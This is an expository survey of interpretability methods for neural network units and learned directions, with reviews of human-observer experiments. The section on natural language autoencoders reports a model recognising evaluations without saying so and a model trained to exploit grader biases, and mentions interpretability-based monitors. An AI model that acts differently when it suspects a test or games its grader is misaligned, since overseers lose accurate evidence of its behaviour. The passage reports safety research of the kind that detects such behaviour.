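Principal component analysis (PCA), which long predates deep learning, finds the direction along which a set of activation vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A layer with n units has at most n principal components. The first k components reconstruct the mean-centred vectors with the lowest squared error that k directions can achieve. This makes PCA very good at compression, but it doesn't encourage a component to respond to only one thing.

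In the earlier example of a layer with two units and three features, A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.71, 0.71). If the three features are independent, equally common and equally strong, the first principal component is (0.71, 0.71), which accounts for two thirds of the variation. This is C's direction, but A and B also activate it, each at 0.71. The second component, (0.71, −0.71), is positive for A and negative for B, so both components are polysemantic. Without C, the variation would be the same in every direction, and PCA could return the directions of A and B or any rotation of them.

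Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, drops the requirement for right angles and forbids negative numbers instead. Put the activation vectors for N inputs into a matrix X, with one row for each input and one column for each unit, and choose a number of components, k. NMF looks for two smaller matrices that minimise

|X − UV|², with every entry of U and V at least 0

The k rows of V are the directions, and each row of U gives the amounts of them that rebuild one activation vector. PCA can subtract components from one another, but NMF can only add them, so if a component includes something absent from the input, no other component can cancel the error. This tends to produce components that correspond to parts. NMF suits units that come after a ReLU, whose activations are never negative, but not the residual stream or gated units, at least without treating positive and negative values separately.

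CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies NMF to image classifiers. It takes photographs that the network assigns to one category, cuts them into crops, and factorises the crops' activations in a late layer. A researcher can then interpret each direction by looking at the crops with the largest amounts of it. If those crops look mixed, CRAFT factorises their activations again in an earlier layer, because the later layer may have merged things that the earlier layer represented separately. It also varies the amounts in U to estimate how much each direction matters for the category. Researchers have also used CRAFT's directions in a test with human observers.

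In the example with A, B and C, NMF with two components would find A and B and describe C as an equal mixture of them. It can therefore separate features that don't line up with units, but it works poorly when there are more features than units. Working on one category at a time makes this less of a problem, since photographs of rabbits presumably contain far fewer features than the whole dataset. But each category then gets its own set of directions, and somebody has to work out which ones are the same across categories.

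### Splitting a unit by what drives it

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, keep the single unit and ask which earlier units were responsible each time it fired. They assume that each of a polysemantic unit's triggers reaches it by a different route. If aᵢ is the activation of unit i in the layer below, its contribution to unit k is

Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ

For an active ReLU unit that reads the layer below directly, the derivative is the weight between the two units, so Rᵢ is the amount that unit i added to the sum. Suppose photographs of a maze and a hairy dog both give unit k an activation of 2. That activation alone can't distinguish the photographs, but the contributions from four earlier units can, since they might be (1.2, 0.8, 0, 0) for the maze and (0, 0, 0.9, 1.1) for the dog.

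PURE computes such a list for each of the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly, then groups the lists with k-means. Each group becomes a "virtual unit", and PURE assigns a new image to the group with the closest centre. In ResNet-50, this separated the maze from the hairy dog and, in another unit, lipstick from wild boar.

Dreyer and colleagues found that grouping the images by the whole activation vector of the unit's own layer worked less well, because the vector also describes everything else in the image. For example, one unit responded to vegetation on the horizon, but the activation vectors for its top images differed depending on whether the picture contained a boat or an aeroplane. The contributions to that unit were much less affected. Measured by CLIP similarity between the cropped images, PURE's groups were almost as distinct as those made by using DINOv2 to compare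 the crops directly.

PURE is useful when the top images for a unit seem to have nothing in common, but like other ways of grouping images, it can't show whether the groups represent one concept or several. If the cat-and-car unit detects a V shape, it might still receive that shape from different earlier units for cats and for cars, and PURE would split it.

Virtual units also don't exist as separate outputs. The next layer receives the same number whether a maze or a dog produced it, so only other units can provide the information to distinguish the two. PURE can therefore explain a particular activation, but it cannot find a feature spread across several units in the layer.

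Tigges and colleagues use a similar approach for units in a language model. They group the small circuits around a unit into what they call modes. For example, one unit for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

### Directions for concepts chosen in advance

If a researcher already knows what to look for, labelled examples can provide a direction. To find a concept vector for stripes, collect images with and without stripes, record their activation vectors in a layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v at right angles to the boundary points towards "more stripes". Been Kim and colleagues, who developed this approach in 2018, also tested whether the direction affects the network's answer. If h(a) is the network's score for "zebra" given the activation vector a, then

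S = ∇h(a) · v

measures how much the score would change after a small step towards stripes. They used the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive as a measure of how much the category depends on the concept.

A concept vector usually involves every unit in the layer, so it can't show whether one unit would have been enough. A sparse probe limits the classifier to k units. With k = 1, it finds the unit that best predicts the concept, and raising k shows how much other units add. Wes Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) to study more than 100 features in seven language models. In early layers, word combinations such as "social security" seemed to be spread across several polysemantic units. In middle layers, they found single units that seemed dedicated to broader contexts, such as the language of a passage.

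Both methods identify where a known concept is represented, but they don't reveal what an unfamiliar unit does or discover concepts that nobody thought to label. A classifier may also use any difference between the two sets of examples. If most of the striped images show animals, v will partly point towards animals. Even a correct direction may carry information that later layers ignore, so Kim and colleagues added the second step.

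### Imitating an MLP with a transcoder

The methods so far, like SAEs, describe activations at one point in the network. They don't show how an MLP block turned its input into its output. A transcoder is a small network trained to imitate that step. It reads the residual stream r where the MLP reads it, and predicts the MLP's output y:

f = ReLU(Wₑr + c)

ŷ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The formulas are almost the same as for an SAE, but training reduces |y − ŷ|² instead of the error in rebuilding the input. As with an SAE, a penalty or a limit on active elements keeps f sparse. Each element reads from a direction eᵢ, which is a row of Wₑ, and writes to a direction dᵢ. A unit in a standard MLP does the same, so a transcoder is in effect a wider MLP that uses few of its units at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 elements to find circuits in Qwen-3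 models.

This makes connections between layers easier to calculate. If we ignore attention and the rescaling that transformers apply to the stream, an element j in one layer adds

fⱼ (eᵢ · dⱼ)

to the weighted sum of element i in a later layer. Only fⱼ depends on the input, so one can see from the weights which elements are able to excite which others. Transcoders assume that the block's computation really does break down into many rarely active pieces of this kind. If it doesn't, the imitation may reach the right output by a different route.

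#### How many elements are just units?

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked what transcoders add to a model's existing units. They examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and compared each transcoder element's two directions with those of every unit. They called an element a "neuron feature" if both its directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same unit.

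Few dictionary elements matched a unit in early layers. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, the share that matched rose from 5.9% in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. Matching elements fire much more often than the rest, so they accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all activations. Much of what a transcoder learns in the second half of the network is therefore a copy of the unit basis.

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that the copied units are also the only reliable part. They were more likely to recur when a transcoder was retrained from a different random start, and they better matched how the real MLP responds to small changes in its input. The retraining result is less clear-cut for wide dictionaries. With 32,000 elements, about 7,600 of the 9,800 that recurred matched a unit. With a million, only about half did (10,500 of 22,000).

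They also tried replacing the MLP with its own most active units, keeping about 50 for each token. This did badly on its own. After they added one trained linear map to the output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, even though the output vector was less accurate. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. That seems right, but the comparison favoured the units, because the linear map was trained directly to match the model's predictions, while transcoders normally learn only to match the MLP's output.

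Transcoders had a clear advantage with specific phrases. The researchers used sparse probes to look for 1,500 two-word phrases, and single units did extremely well by the usual measure, with an average AUROC of 0.988. But the text that most activated each chosen unit almost never contained the phrase, while the text that most activated the chosen transcoder elements contained it in 75.6% of cases. A probe only has to separate the phrase from the other text in its test set, so it can succeed with a unit that responds to something broader. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents the concept.

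The gap may be smaller in models with more units. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which divides its MLPs into many "experts" and uses only some of them for each token, the top text contained the phrase for 20.1% of the chosen units.

So transcoders can separate the many rare and specific things that a single unit responds to, and they are probably most useful in early layers. In late layers, a researcher tracing the main steps of a computation may learn much the same from the units.

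### Splitting the weights

A transcoder replaces part of the network with something that behaves similarly. Parameter decomposition instead divides the network's own weights into parts. The reason, according to Goodfire's summary of the method, is that reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them.

In Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

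W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

When the matrix receives an input x, part c contributes (v_c · x)u_c, which is u_c scaled by how far x lies along v_c. If x is at right angles to v_c, the part contributes nothing. An extra term holds whatever the parts leave out, so the parts and this term always add up to the original weights.

The unit basis is one way to split an MLP's first matrix into parts. Each part is the row of weights leading into one unit, so it writes only to that unit. VPD could produce exactly these parts, but it could also produce a part that writes to several units. It can use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

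There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, and VPD looks for parts with four properties:

- They add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible matter for any one input.
- The parts that matter are enough to produce the model's output, whichever of the others are removed.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The third condition is much stricter than it may look. Suppose two parts write equal and opposite vectors on a certain input. Removing just one would change the output, but removing both would not, so a test that removed all the supposedly unused parts together would not detect that either matters. An earlier version of the method removed random selections of parts, completely or partially, and could miss the damaging selections. VPD searches for the selection that does the most harm and trains the parts to withstand it.

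Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The resulting parts were about as interpretable as transcoder elements and suffered less from feature splitting, where one feature turns into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. The method also works on attention blocks, which run several attention calculations, or heads, side by side. Many of the parts it found there spanned several heads. One pair together detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing the relevant parts by hand.

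Linsefors, a co-author of VPD, used its low count of active MLP parts as evidence against superposition in MLP units. VPD could have found more parts than units, so the low count is some evidence, but a model this small may not be typical. The count would be much more persuasive if it held in a model hundreds of times larger.

VPD is also limited because it relies on different inputs using different parts of the model to tell those parts apart. In a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the forum LessWrong, one participant notes that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

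Parameter decomposition differs from transcoders partly in what training rewards. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be rewritten as a parameter decomposition, with the encoder's rows as v_c and the decoder's directions as u_c. Each part is then active only when its weighted sum is positive. However, an ordinary transcoder has no requirement that its parts add up to the real weights.

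### Translating activations into text

All of these methods produce numbered parts that someone still has to interpret. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a method that goes straight to text. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h from the residual stream of the model under study and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average of

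|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. An SAE has to squeeze the vector through a small number of active elements. An NLA has to squeeze it through a text of up to about 500 tokens.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of activation vectors from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each vector.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into a vector, and measure the error.
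4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error.
5. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors.

Nothing in the loss requires the text to make sense to a person. Both models begin as copies of the model under study, and without initial training the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained the pair on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, after which it explained 30–40% of the variation. Full training raised this to 60–80%. They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

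#### What NLAs have been good for

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, often before anything in the prompt clearly pointed to it. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training examples and found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

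They also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested that the model recognised the test in more than 5% of the transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. The percentages are rough, since a transcript counted if any one of 50 sampled tokens was flagged. But they fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. In a separate experiment, they rose or fell as expected when the researchers steered the model's activations towards or away from recognising a test.

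Another experiment compared NLAs with SAEs by having AI agents find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The researchers had trained this model to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. The SAE had an element for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases. The comparison somewhat favours the NLA, because its two models began as copies of the odd model and so already contained what it had learned. The choice of layer also mattered, because an NLA trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the connection between them.

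#### What a fluent description can hide

NLAs often invent details. Given a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer might name a historical source that isn't in the passage. Broad themes were more often correct than specific details, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Researchers can check claims about the input against the text, but they can't do this for the claims that interest them most, which are about what the model was planning or suspecting.

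The preparation also shapes the descriptions. Claude wrote the original summaries under instructions to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point in the text. This must be partly why an NLA seems to reveal a model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

Editing the descriptions provides better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned a plan to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house", although the edit worked only about half the time and sometimes gave odd results.

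The main limitation of an NLA for the question of single units is that it doesn't decompose the vector. It can't show which directions in the vector led to a phrase, and the verbalizer may infer something that the vector doesn't contain. It also takes a lot of compute, with about 500 tokens of output for every vector. But it doesn't assume that features are linear, so it might pick up a feature that lies along a curve, for instance. It's a good way to find a hypothesis about a particular output, which a researcher can then test with units or SAE elements.

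### The move away from full decomposition

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and descriptions of models at other levels of abstraction.

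Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less dependable way to catch bad behaviour. Researchers also need to explain particular incidents soon after they happen. But Lindsey points to the record of decomposition too, writing that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this translation now support monitors that Anthropic uses, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

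Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where the team can measure progress.

These decisions are evidence that full decomposition has taken longer to produce useful results than its supporters hoped. They are much weaker evidence about whether it is better to decompose a network into units or learned directions, since a team could believe either basis is sound and still find it too slow for a model about to be released.

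### Roles and fillers

A list of active features can leave out how they are arranged. If the vector for a sentence were just the sum of the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990. Each word is a filler with a vector f, and each position is a role with a vector r. Multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r gives a grid of numbers, f ⊗ r, that represents the word in that position. The sum of these grids represents the whole sentence.

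To see how this works, let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Leaving out the verb and writing each grid as a list of four numbers, we get

cats chase dogs: (1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, −1) = (1, 1, 1, −1)

dogs chase cats: (0, 0, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 0, 0) = (1, −1, 1, 1)

The sentences now have different vectors. If each number were the activation of a unit, the first unit would be active whenever cats appear in either role, while the second would be positive for cats as the subject and negative for cats as the object. We can find the subject of the first sentence by taking the dot product of each half of its list with the subject vector and dividing by 2, which gives (1, 0), the vector for cats.

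McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks represent structure in this way. Smolensky was one of the researchers. They choose the roles and fillers for a set of inputs, and then learn vectors for them, along with a matrix W and a constant b, so that

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

comes as close as possible to the network's own vector. Then they put the approximation into the network in place of the real vector. If the output stays the same, the approximation has kept what the network needs.

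It worked well for small networks trained on tasks such as reversing a list of letters, and they found the same kind of structure in all seven large language models they studied. They examined one of these, GPT-OSS-20b, in more depth on arithmetic, logic, code and language. They could also edit the structure. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

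An SAE could represent these sentences by giving each pair its own element, such as one for "cats as subject". But a thousand words in ten roles would need 10,000 elements, compared with 1,010 role and filler vectors. More importantly, separate elements wouldn't explain why the approximation works for new pairs. McCoy and colleagues fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked on sentences where "scientist" was the subject. That is hard to explain unless the network represents the word and its role separately.

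If this is right, a unit can look polysemantic because it takes part in many role-filler pairs, and no choice of top examples would make the rule obvious. The method can find the rule, but only if a researcher guesses suitable roles, which is fairly easy for arithmetic or simple sentences and much harder for a passage of ordinary text. Because the matrix W is flexible, a good fit doesn't uniquely identify the network's real role vectors, so the edits and the new pairs are better evidence than the fit.

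| Method | Main assumption | What it needs | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | The important directions are at right angles and vary most | Activations | Compressing a layer |
| NMF, as in CRAFT | Features only add, and there are fairly few | Non-negative activations, usually for one category | Finding the parts a classifier uses for a category |
| PURE | Different triggers reach a unit by different routes | The unit's top inputs and the layer below | Sorting a unit's mixed examples |
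| Concept vectors and sparse probes | A linear classifier can detect the concept | Labelled examples | Locating a concept already in mind |
| Transcoders | Sparse elements can imitate an MLP | The MLP's inputs and outputs | Tracing circuits, especially through specific features in early layers |
| Parameter decomposition | Each input uses few parts of the weights | The whole model and costly training | Explaining or editing the computation itself |
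| Natural language autoencoders | Text can carry most of what a vector contains | Two further language models | Suggesting hypotheses about one output |
| Role-filler codes | Vectors combine contents with positions | A guess at the roles and fillers | Inputs whose structure matters |

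## Tests with human observers

Researchers decompose a layer in the hope that people will understand the parts more easily than single units. They can test this with methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people respond to stimuli such as images and sounds. They ask people to make predictions from a set of images and count how often the predictions are right, rather than asking whether the images look clear.

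### Which image excites the unit?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced the task that most later studies use. In each trial, a participant sees:

- up to nine reference images that strongly excite a unit, on one side of the screen;
- up to nine that excite it as little as possible, on the other side;
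- two new photographs in the middle, one that strongly excites the unit and one that doesn't.

The participant chooses the new photograph that they think excites the unit. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants don't have to say what the reference images have in common, so the task also works for patterns that are hard to put into words.

Borowski and colleagues tested how much synthesised images help people understand InceptionV1. Ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised reference images and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs. With no reference images, they did little better than chance.

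One objection is that the task unfairly favours photographs, because the new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how a network handles natural images. That is reasonable, but synthesised images might still help show something the task doesn't test, such as whether a unit responds to birds or to the branches they usually sit on.

A second experiment, with 23 people, compared ways of presenting the images. With one strongly exciting image and nothing else, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for synthesised images. With nine of each kind, it was 91% and 72%. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than those without.

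The researchers chose new photographs from the extremes of each unit's range to find out how well people could do under the best conditions. Even so, they write that participants often surprised them by finding the right answer, and that they couldn't tell how the participants had done it. Later work showed that people can sometimes get the answer without understanding the unit.

### Which part of the image matters?

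In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made the task more demanding. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit, then covered part of each with a plain square. They placed one square where it lowered the activation as much as possible and the other where it lowered it as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. If the unit responds to birds, for example, covering the bird should lower the activation more than covering the branch.

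This should have suited synthesised images, since their supporters argue that they isolate what causes a unit to fire. But the 323 crowd workers who took part didn't do much better with them:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |

A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object is easier to see, was right 63% of the time. People shown reference images of any kind did only about four percentage points better than this rule. The two lead researchers also did the task and scored only slightly higher than the crowd workers.

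The square had a fixed size, so it must sometimes have covered only part of what mattered, or other things as well. Accuracy was high for a few units, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but close to chance for most. People can apparently recognise the kind of photograph that strongly activates a unit without knowing which part of it causes the activation.

### Are units clearer in larger networks?

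If units are mixed because a network has too few of them, adding units might make each one clearer. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this on nine image networks, using the forced-choice task. The smallest network, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units.

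Observers were about 80% accurate for every network when the reference images were photographs. None of the newer networks had clearer units than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs did slightly worse. Photographs helped observers more than synthesised images did in every network.

This is evidence against a simple version of the superposition account, in which a larger network uses its extra units to separate features that shared a unit in a smaller network. But a larger network may also learn more features, so it could be just as short of units as the smaller one.

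The 80% accuracy also came from an easier version of the task, because the new photographs were again taken from the extremes of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs with less extreme activations, accuracy fell sharply. The result is therefore evidence that people can recognise what activates a unit most strongly, but it doesn't establish that they can predict how the unit responds to most images.

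### Scoring combinations of units without new participants

Testing people is slow and expensive, so in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced human observers with a program. It scores a direction by the average similarity of the five photographs that activate it most, as measured by a separate image network.

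The researchers first checked whether the program chose the same photographs as the people in the nine-network study. It predicted people's choices moderately well in the early layers of ResNet-50, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, but poorly in later layers, so they studied an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small images.

The layer had 256 units. Klindt and colleagues used k-means to divide its activation vectors into 256 groups and took the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher on average than the units, and also scored higher than directions from PCA, NMF and a small SAE.

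Adding just two units together sometimes helped. If I(a) is the score of unit a, they measured the benefit of combining units a and b as

I(a + b) − max[I(a), I(b)]

For most pairs, the combination was less clear than the better of the two units, but for a good share of pairs it was clearer. Units that were already clear benefited least from being combined, which makes sense if adding another unit only dilutes them.

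Several things weaken this evidence. The 256 units form 32,640 pairs, so some would improve by luck. K-means also has a built-in advantage, because it points each direction at a group of similar activation vectors, which usually come from similar images. The group centres scored higher than the units even in untrained networks, so at least some of the difference doesn't come from what a network has learned.

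Automatic scores like this one also need checking against people's judgements in each new setting. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes user studies that check automatic measures of clarity, similarity and polysemanticity. It is more convincing to show people images for units and for learned directions and compare how well they do with each.

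### Units against dictionary elements

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with human observers for *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. The paper's revised version from March 2026 describes the experiments most fully. The researchers recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed the attention checks and met the other criteria. They used 80 units from each of two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16 (an older image classifier). Each participant saw images for either units or dictionary elements, but not both.

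They found a matching dictionary element for each unit as follows:

1. Take the 300 photographs that excite the unit most.
2. Record the activations of the unit's whole layer on these photographs.
3. Use CRAFT, which is based on NMF, to find ten elements that rebuild these activations.
4. Keep the element that is the most active of the ten on the largest number of photographs.
5. Rank the unit's 2,500 most exciting and 400 least exciting photographs by how strongly they activate this element, and choose reference images from the ranking.

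Colin and colleagues chose NMF over an SAE because it suits these layers, which have no negative activations, and because they consider it more stable. A gradient-based estimate suggested that the elements affected the networks' answers about as much as the units did in ResNet50, and slightly more in VGG16, so the test compared the units with patterns that the networks also use.

#### Getting the answer by elimination

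The first experiment used the original task and revealed a problem with it. In one trial, the images that excited the unit least showed monkeys, and so did one of the two new photographs. A participant could infer that monkeys didn't excite the unit and choose the other photograph without knowing what did.

For the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut by matching the categories on both sides of the screen. If the strongly exciting images showed certain kinds of dog, they looked for the same kinds of dog among the 400 photographs that excited the unit least. If there weren't enough, they used a broader category. After looking through the resulting trials, they judged that the matching had only partly worked.

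| Experiment | Dictionary elements | Units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16, matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 points |

People did significantly better with dictionary elements in all three. Matching the categories also increased the difference for ResNet50. We would expect this if elimination had helped people more with units, whose reference images are more confusing, though different people took part in the two experiments.

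#### Deeper layers

Accuracy with dictionary elements rose with layer depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 for ResNet50 and 0.38 for VGG16. For units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correcting for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that dictionary elements have a bigger advantage in deeper layers.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a significant correlation for elements and a non-significant one for units don't show that the two correlations differ. If we treat the two sets of 80 as independent, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors for ResNet50 and 1.0 for VGG16. A larger gain in deeper layers is plausible, since units there tend to respond to more complicated things, but 80 units per network are too few to be sure.

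#### Which network is easier to understand?

With dictionary elements, ResNet50 was significantly easier to understand than VGG16. With units, VGG16 scored slightly higher, but the difference wasn't significant. Someone choosing a network partly for readability could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the basis they used.

Colin and colleagues think the reason is that ResNet50 has more superposition, which makes its units look worse. To support this, they measured how closely each dictionary element lines up with a single unit. For an element with direction d in a layer of n units, the score is

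(√n − |d|₁/|d|₂) / (√n − 1)

where |d|₁ is the sum of the sizes of its weights and |d|₂ is its length. An element that uses only one unit scores 1, and one that uses all units equally scores 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

In a layer of 256 units, an element spread evenly over 100 units would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over 86 would score 0.45. So the elements in both networks combine many units, and the difference between the networks is small. The score also may not measure superposition. If many of a unit's top photographs show dogs on grass, NMF may well produce an element that combines units for fur, snouts and grass. That element would be spread over several units even if each unit responded to only one thing.

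#### How much better are the dictionary elements?

If people either recognise the pattern or guess, an accuracy of 76.2% would mean that they recognised it in about 52% of trials, and 85.1% would mean about 70%. This improvement is useful, but much smaller than it would be if the units were meaningless and the elements clear.

The way Colin and colleagues chose the elements may also explain some of the difference. If 60% of a unit's top photographs show dogs and 40% show cars, the unit's reference images will be a mixture. CRAFT can separate the two patterns, and the researchers then test only the more common one, so the participant sees nine images of dogs. The element is easier to understand partly because the test leaves out the cars.

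They had reasons for this choice. Some of the ten elements probably capture only noise, so choosing one at random would bias the comparison against the dictionary, while choosing the one that most affects the network's answer would bias it against the units. But we could make the unit's images more coherent by grouping them and showing only the largest group. If people did as well with that group as with the dictionary element, the dictionary's advantage would come from selecting images rather than from finding a better direction.

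The experiment is therefore good evidence that a unit's top photographs often contain a pattern clearer than the whole set. It is weaker evidence for dictionaries learned from a layer's activations on all kinds of images, as SAE dictionaries usually are. Colin and colleagues recommend testing such dictionaries next.

### How well people do with almost no information

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, May 2026), much of the same team measured how well people can do the forced-choice task by elimination. They repeated the task with units from two of the nine networks in the 2023 study. They kept the images that excite a unit least, but replaced the strongly exciting ones with photographs ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000 by how much they excite it. People can learn very little from these photographs about what the unit responds to, so they should have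 been right about half the time.

Observers were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Part of any score on this task may therefore come from elimination, and how much depends on the network.

This is enough to change a ranking. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, which puts the transformer ahead. The correction is rough, though, because someone who recognises the pattern doesn't need to eliminate anything.

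The control used only units, so it doesn't show how much elimination helps with dictionary elements. If elimination helps more with elements, it could explain some of their advantage, since that advantage was only four to nine points and the ResNet-50 baseline was ten points above chance. The matched-category experiment makes this less likely, because the elements' advantage grew when Colin and colleagues made elimination harder.

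### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then replaced the forced choice with two tasks that people cannot solve by ruling out options. In both, people see a synthesised picture of a dictionary element, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where it is active in each photograph.

In the localizability task, participants click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the element to be active. The researchers compare the click with a heatmap for that photograph. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap values are no higher than the value where the person clicked, and let q be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

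0.5 p/q if p is below q

0.5 + 0.5 (p − q)/(1 − q) otherwise

If 70% of the pixels have below-average activation (q = 0.7), a click on a spot more active than 85% of the pixels scores 0.75. A click on a spot with average activation always scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. But random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5q, or 0.40 here. This puts elements that are active in a small area at a disadvantage, because more than half of their pixels usually have below-average activation.

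In the semanticity task, people write a short description of the element. CLIP then scores the description's plausibility, or how well it matches the parts of the photographs where the element is most active. A language model measures agreement, or how similar different people's descriptions of the same element are.

#### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues used these tasks to compare six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on the final layer of each model. They chose 559 photographs and tested the three elements that mattered most to each photograph's classification.

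| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 0.80 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, base size | 0.86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 0.80 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 0.80 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 0.71 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 0.71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models are the same size as the larger supervised model, but they did worse than it on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility look tiny because the scores run only from about 0.13 to 0.35, with chance at 0.19.

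People were most confident about DINOv2, although it scored lowest on localizability and agreement. Asking people how clear an element seems is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it.

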